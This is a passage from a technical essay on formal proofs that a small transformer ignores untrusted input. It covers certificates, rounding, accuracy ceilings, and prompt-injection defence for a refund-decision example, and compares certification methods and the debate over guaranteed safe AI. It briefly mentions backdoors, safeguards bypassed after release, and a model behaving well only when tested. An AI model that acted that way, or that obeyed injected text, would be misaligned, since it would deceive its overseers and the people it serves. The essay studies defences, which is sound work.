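This machinery covers little of a transformer. Marabou's proof production handles linear maps and several piecewise-linear functions, including ReLU, but not softmax or the product of a query and a key when both can vary. If another method supplied linear bounds on attention's output, and a feed-forward block followed attention with no normalisation in between, Marabou could prove the last part of an insensitivity claim. Jiang and colleagues check C-RASP programs rather than trained weights. Their tools avoid rounding because those programs work with whole numbers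 and true-or-false values.

A proof written in a proof assistant can still leave out rounding. In 2017, Selsam, Liang and Dill used Lean to prove that a machine-learning system called Certigrad computed its gradients correctly, but their theorem was about real numbers and the system ran on floating-point numbers. Extending such a proof to floating-point numbers requires a formal definition of rounding, such as the one in Flocq, a Rocq library for floating-point arithmetic.

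### A certificate for the exact one-head test

The exact test for one head needs no case splits. For each competitor j, it checks that the sum of w(m + c) over positions is positive, where w is a position's raw weight, m is its margin for the winner k over j, and c is the constant margin from the rest of the model.

A certificate for this test could store:

- a cryptographic hash of the weights and the vocabulary, which identifies the exact files;
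- the prefix, the query token, the number of free tokens and the winner k;
- an interval for the raw weight of each fixed position, and of each token at each free position;
- for each competitor, a number F that is no higher than the fixed positions' total;
- for each competitor and each free position p, a number L_p that is no higher than the term of any token there.

The checker confirms the hash and the intervals, checks F and every L_p against the weights, and then checks that F plus the sum of the L_p is positive for each competitor. Weights in binary formats are exact fractions, so the checker can add and multiply them without rounding. It needs intervals for square roots, exponentials, and the rotary encoding's sines and cosines. To bound e^0.5, for example, it adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0208… and shows that the remaining terms of the series total at most 0.0029, so e^0.5 is between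 1.6458 and 1.6488.

Checking the numbers L_p for 25 free tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, because any token could be the worst. The search took as many, so the certificate makes the checker simpler but not faster. A looser version of the certificate uses each token's least favourable raw weight over all 25 positions and needs only about 930 million comparisons.

To account for rounding when the model runs, the checker subtracts 2r from every m. In the toy model, with logits near 20, rounding the final results to bfloat16 gives r = 0.0625. The fixed total drops from 18 to 16.875, and the term for y drops from −4 to −4.5. With four copies of y, the total is now −1.125, so the proof fails. With three copies, the total is 3.375, so the proof still holds for three free tokens if no other rounding occurs.

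A certificate for reorderings can save much more time. For each competitor, it stores a number u for each position and a number v for each token, such that u + v is never higher than the table entry for that position and token. Every order uses each position and each token once, so its total is at least the sum of all the stored numbers. For "heavy", "fish" and "cords", the position numbers −3, 0 and 0 and the token numbers 3, −2 and −3 satisfy all nine inequalities. They add up to −5, the lowest total found by solving the assignment problem. With 25 tokens, the checker makes 625 comparisons per competitor instead of solving an assignment problem.

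For arbitrary continuations, the central lemma in a proof assistant would be:

*Suppose all raw weights are positive, F is at most the fixed positions' total of w(m + c), and each L_p is at most w(m + c) for every token allowed at free position p. If F plus the sum of the L_p is positive, then k beats j on every allowed continuation.*

The proof adds up the inequalities and divides by the sum of the raw weights, which is positive. The formal proof also needs theorems that justify the intervals for exponentials and square roots. Most of the work would probably go into defining the model, including its normalisation, its rotary encoding and the scaling of its attention scores. If that definition contained a mistake, the proof would still be valid, but it would be about a different model.

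### Checks for someone who receives a proof

1. **Identify the model.** Compare the hash with the weights that actually run. A bfloat16 copy of single-precision weights is a different model.
2. **Read the claim.** Find the prefix, the query token, the allowed tokens and the lengths that it covers. Check whether it concerns arbitrary continuations or only reorderings.
3. **Compare the formulas with the software.** Evaluate the proof's definition of the model on a few inputs and compare the output logits with the running model's. Errors in normalisation or in the scaling of attention scores should show up here.
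4. **Find out who checked the derivation.** If no proof assistant did, work through the lemmas by hand, especially where differences turn into absolute values.
5. **Look for the rounding bound.** It should name the precision of each operation, cover every order of addition that the software might use, and leave the smallest margin above 2r.
6. **Test the checker.** Run it on another machine, then change one number in the certificate so that an inequality fails. The checker should reject the altered version.
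7. **Look for unchecked steps.** Preprocessing may fall outside the certificate. In a proof assistant, list the axioms that the theorem uses, because a placeholder for a missing proof will appear among them.
8. **Try to refute the claim.** Run the deployed model on random continuations and on those with the smallest margins. If two allowed continuations give different next tokens, the claim is false for that model, whatever the checker reports.

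## What the proof says about a deployed model

A proof that passes all these checks still establishes only a narrow claim, and its usefulness depends on the question being asked. One of the uses that Stambler and colleagues propose requires a proof, but some of the others don't.

### Showing that a model gets a task wrong

They suggest using their method to find cases where a model is bound to make mistakes. A model that ignores part of its input will fail at any task whose answer depends on that part, such as parity or finding a bug in a program.

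Two runs of the model can show that it fails, without a proof. Suppose the model has to say whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Flipping one bit changes the correct answer, so if the model gives the same output before and after the flip, at least one of the outputs is wrong. This test works on a model of any size and needs no bounds. A proof adds only the extent of the failure. If the model gives the same token for all 33,554,432 strings of 25 free bits, it is wrong on at least half of them, but testing a few thousand random strings would give nearly the same figure.

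The kind of proof in the 2025 experiment can't show that a model fails at parity, because reordering bits doesn't change how many of them are ones. Proofs about reordering suit tasks where order matters, such as checking code, but two runs of the model are enough to show a failure there too.

### Ruling out every prompt

Stambler and colleagues also propose proving that no prompt of a given length can make a model compute a certain function. This claim does need a universal proof, because it covers every prompt. In that proof, the task input is the prefix and the prompt is the continuation.

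Suppose a program proves that the model's next token after the input x is k for every ten-token prompt. If k is the wrong answer for x, no ten-token prompt can make the model answer x correctly, so none can make it right on every input. If k is the right answer, the proof shows only that the model gets x right with every such prompt.

Proofs for many inputs set an upper limit on the model's accuracy. If a test has 1,000 inputs, and the model provably gives a fixed wrong token on 300 of them, then no prompt of the length covered by the proofs can raise its score above 70 per cent.

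A prompt could also change the answer format, for example by asking for "cat" if the number of ones is even and "dog" if it is odd, which makes it unclear which token counts as wrong. A pair of proofs can avoid this problem by showing that, for every prompt, the model gives the same next token after one input with an even number of ones and another with an odd number. Then no prompt can make the model distinguish those two inputs in its next token, whatever the answer format.

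These results apply only to long inputs and short prompts, because the input has to outweigh the prompt. With a 20-bit input, a 200-token prompt and equal attention scores throughout, about 90 per cent of the attention would fall on the prompt. The results also assume that the prompt comes after the input, but people usually put instructions first. In a one-layer model, putting the prompt first changes only the distances. In a deeper model with a causal mask, it would make the input's states depend on the prompt at every layer, and the proof was manageable because those states were constant.

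A proof about one token also does not rule out a prompt that gets the model to work through the problem in writing before it answers. To rule that out, the program would have to extend the proof to every generated token up to the answer.

### Counting insensitive prefixes

Stambler and colleagues propose measuring a model's capacity by how often it is insensitive. For a given text length, they would call a model more "powerful" if fewer prefixes overwhelm it. An advantage of this measure is that it needs no test questions.

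With their algorithms, the number of proven cases would depend on how tight the bounds are. Suppose two models are each insensitive after 40 out of 100 sampled prefixes, and the program proves this for 30 prefixes in one model and 5 in the other. The second model would look more powerful only because its weights make the bounds looser. An exact test would avoid this problem, but its result would still depend on which prefixes, query token and continuation length the tester chose.

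Sensitivity also probably doesn't measure ability. A model that picked its next token by scrambling the whole input would almost always be sensitive, but it would be useless. A good model asked for the capital of France should keep answering "Paris" when irrelevant words follow the question. The accuracy ceiling above seems more informative because it counts only the cases where the fixed answer is wrong.

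Stambler and colleagues also note that text that makes a model ignore other text could make it ignore part of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so safety evaluations might look for such cases.

### Protecting a verdict from an untrusted field

A developer may also want the model to be insensitive. Suppose a shop uses a model to decide whether a refund request arrived within 30 days. The prompt contains the rules, the two dates and a comment of up to 25 tokens from the customer, and the model answers "yes" or "no". The comment should make no difference, but a customer could write one that steers the model towards "yes", an attack called prompt injection. If the model is insensitive to the comment, this attack can't succeed.

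The proof doesn't show that the verdict is right, since a model that outputs "yes" for every request would pass. It also doesn't apply to the next customer, whose different dates make a new prefix, so each request needs its own proof.

For a one-layer model with one head, these repeated proofs would take little compute. In the exact test, the free tokens' terms don't depend on the prefix, so the program can compute their lowest totals once for each verdict and store them. For a new request with 500 fixed tokens, it only has to add up about 15 million terms, one for each pair of fixed token and competitor.

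The shop may not need full insensitivity, because it mainly wants to stop a "no" from turning into a "yes". A comment that changed "no" to "No" would do no harm. Ghitu and Wicker make this distinction for attacks on training data in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). They call an output *stable* if an attacker can't change it at all, and *valid* if an attacker can't turn it into something harmful. For the refund prompt, validity means that "no" always scores higher than "yes". The exact test then has to compare "no" with only one other token instead of 30,521, and a model can pass it even though some comments change its output.

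If the verdict should never depend on the comment, the shop could leave the comment out of the prompt and wouldn't need a proof. A proof is more useful when the prompt has to include the comment, perhaps because the model later replies to it, or when an auditor is examining a system someone else built. Insensitivity would be a fault in a spam filter, which has to read the untrusted text to judge it.

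### From the proof to a running service

The proof assumes greedy choice, but many services sample instead. A small W still limits how much each token's probability can change. If no output logit changes by more than W, the numerator and denominator of the softmax each change by at most a factor of e^W, so each probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2W). At W = 0.1, this factor is 1.22, so a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise to at most 1.22 per cent. At W = 1, the factor is 7.4. Services often divide the logits by a temperature T before sampling, which changes the factor to e^(2W/T).

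A large margin gives a separate guarantee. If the winner leads every competitor by at least g on every continuation, then with BERT's vocabulary its probability is at least

1 / (1 + 30,521 × e^(−g)).

This is 99.1 per cent for g = 15, but only 42 per cent for g = 10.

Many services also discard unlikely tokens before they sample. A tiny change in the logits can then move a token across the cut-off and raise its probability from zero to a positive value, which violates the e^(2W) bound. A service that needs only a verdict can avoid these complications by always choosing the most likely token.

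Longer answers are harder to certify. Under greedy choice, each generated token needs its own proof, and in the 2025 generation test the guarantee often failed after a few tokens. Under sampling, the factors by which each token's probability can change are multiplied together. With W = 0.1 at each step, the probability of a particular 20-token answer can change by a factor of up to about 55, and the bound on W has to hold at every step of that answer. Ghitu and Wicker encounter the same difficulty with poisoned training data, where a certificate for a later token is valid only if the attack leaves all earlier tokens unchanged.

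Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions the customer's comment, the generated text will differ from one comment to the next, and the chain of proofs stops where the text first differs. The final verdict may still be the same for every comment, but this method can't prove it.

Chat services put the user's text into a template, which usually adds a marker at the end of the user's turn and another at the start of the model's answer. The last marker is the query token, and the proof has to include everything the template adds. The template fits the method fairly well, because the final token is the same for every request.

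Field length is harder to handle, because a proof for exactly 25 free tokens doesn't cover 24, and a comment of 100 characters might take 20 tokens or 60. The service can reject comments longer than 25 tokens and pad shorter ones to that length. One proof then covers every accepted comment, because each is one of the continuations the proof allows. The service should also tokenize the comment separately from the rest of the prompt. Otherwise, the comment's first characters may merge with the end of the prefix into a different token, and the prefix will no longer match the one in the proof.

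To save memory, services often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, such as eight or four. The proof must use the quantised weights and include a rounding allowance that holds for any batch size. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. If each sub-network can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, other people's requests in the same batch can affect where a token goes, so the output can depend on text that the proof doesn't cover.

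Any update to the weights, the tokeniser, the template or the system prompt ends the guarantee until someone runs the proof again.

The comment can also influence the model through tool results, for example if the model searches a database for words from the comment. A sound proof would have to treat those results as free tokens too. If there are 2,000 free tokens and they score no higher than the prefix tokens, the prefix must be 38,000 tokens long to keep the free mass to 5 per cent. It is simpler to let the model reach its verdict before it calls any tool.

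### Guarantees for larger models

No published method can prove that a large language model ignores part of its input, but other methods give weaker or different guarantees for such models.

*Statistical certification* estimates how often a model misbehaves. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing the prompts to test. The tester builds a graph of related items, and the program draws random pieces of it and turns them into prompts. To test long conversations, for example, the tester can make each node a harmful question and link questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph then gives a conversation that moves naturally from one question to the next. The program runs the model on many samples, counts the failures and computes a range that contains the true failure rate with a chosen confidence, usually 95 per cent.

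They found that Qwen-VL, which reads images and text, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time when the task was to turn right in the rain. The four-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under hostile prompts. For the second result, they combined sampling with a verifier that bounds the model's whole distribution of outputs for each sampled prompt.

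Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical guarantees the strongest attainable in practice. They argue that proofs from the weights don't scale and that owners of the leading models don't release the weights. They also think some failures are inevitable because there are so many possible inputs. Their case is reasonable for ordinary use but weaker for the refund prompt, because an attacker doesn't choose comments at random and needs only one that works.

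Some proofs give a failure rate without sampling. They bound the model's behaviour on typical inputs and then bound the probability of the rest. The one-head test suits this approach because its numerator is a sum with one term per position. In the toy model with output tokens A and B, the fixed tokens contribute 18, and each free token contributes −3, −4 or 4. A is certain to win with up to four free tokens. With five tokens drawn independently and with equal chances, a standard argument known as a Chernoff bound shows that for any positive λ, the probability that A does not win outright is at most

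e^(−18λ) × ((e^(3λ) + e^(4λ) + e^(−4λ)) / 3)⁵.

At λ = 0.6, the formula gives 12.5 per cent, while the true figure is 16 continuations out of 243, or 6.6 per cent. The formula needs only one factor per position, so it stays easy to compute when there are too many continuations to list. Like sampling, though, it covers only random inputs, not deliberately chosen ones.

*Bounded model checking* examines the possible outputs for a single input. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a tree of the texts a model might generate. At each step, their program follows the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90 per cent, or until it reaches a maximum number of tokens, such as three. It puts the remaining tokens into one unexplored branch. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability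 that the explored texts have some property, such as gender bias.

If the program covers 90 per cent of the probability at each step, it covers 59 per cent after five tokens, and the other 41 per cent could contain anything. With three branches per step, the tree has 243 complete texts after five tokens and about 3.5 billion after twenty. The result also holds only for the exact input. In experiments, replacing a word with a synonym could change the model's behaviour considerably.

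Developers can also design the system so that untrusted text has little influence. Ghitu and Wicker describe an earlier design by Xiang and colleagues (2024) for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model reads each document separately and the system combines the answers, so a malicious document can't affect how the model reads the others. In a simple majority vote, if seven of ten documents lead to "yes" and two to "no", an attacker who controls two documents can at most change the count to five against four, and "yes" still wins.

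Ghitu and Wicker apply the same principle to training. They split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k training examples can't alter the result. As in the margin rule, the factor of two arises because each change can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. They certified tool calls against attackers who change up to 0.5 per cent of the data. The drawback is that every answer requires running every model.

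CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a design for assistants that use tools. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A separate model, which can't call tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks actions that break the security rules. An email therefore can't add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false value, such as a wrong date.

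| Approach | What it covers | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity proof | Every allowed continuation of one prefix | The same next token | The token may be wrong, and published proofs cover only a one-layer model |
| Statistical certification | Prompts from a chosen distribution | A range for the failure rate, with stated confidence | Attackers can look for the rare failures |
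| Proof for typical inputs | Inputs from a known distribution | A ceiling on the failure rate | Attackers can look for the rare failures |
| Bounded model checking | Likely outputs for one input | Exact probabilities for the explored outputs | Other inputs and unexplored outputs |
| Separate reading and voting | A limited number of malicious documents | The same combined answer | The answer may be wrong |
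| CaMeL | Untrusted text that the assistant reads | The text can't add steps to the program | The text can supply false values |

A design-based solution is best for the refund decision. Ordinary code can subtract one date from the other, and the model can read the comment only when it drafts the reply.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

These comparisons reflect a broader disagreement about whether developers should have to prove that their AI systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

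Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

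"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that a guarantee should have three parts. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. In an insensitivity proof, the specification is that the next token stays the same, and the mathematical definition of the transformer takes the place of the world model. The proof needs no description of customers, shops or harm, which makes it feasible but limits what it can guarantee.

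Singh and Chawla (2025), in *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, add that formal methods can guide training and help explain a model's behaviour, as well as check the finished model. Advocates have since made larger claims. The abstract of a keynote at PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, promises methods that certify the security of generated code and produce agents that provably obey formal constraints, including privacy constraints.

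Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against such hopes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk.

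Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as hard, since a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. He expects AI to help with the proofs, but not with the models and specifications until it is too late. Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

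In a comment on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He mainly wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. Another commenter objected that it is much harder to prove that a program won't harm anything else. To show that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, the proof would have to describe that server.

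*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, answers Dickson at length. It argues that a world model can be useful without being precise, as long as it never excludes something that could happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, for instance, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. The check would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. Algorithm 1 makes the same trade-off. The reply answers the objection about precision fairly well, but it doesn't fully answer Dickson's point about DNA, because he also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell.

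The two sides largely agree about chatbots. The reply concedes that the approach isn't promising there, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave, though further work may help.

Insensitivity is a partial exception to that concession, because one can define it exactly without first defining harm, and it can matter for security. The obstacle here is computational, because the bounds become too loose in deep models.

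However, Dickson's objection about identity applies in full. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model that answers is the one in the proof, and the hash in a certificate doesn't help because the customer never sees the weights. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication backed by tamper-resistant hardware, which would show which model a server is running. Without something like this, an insensitivity proof is useful mainly to the company that runs the model and to auditors who can inspect it.
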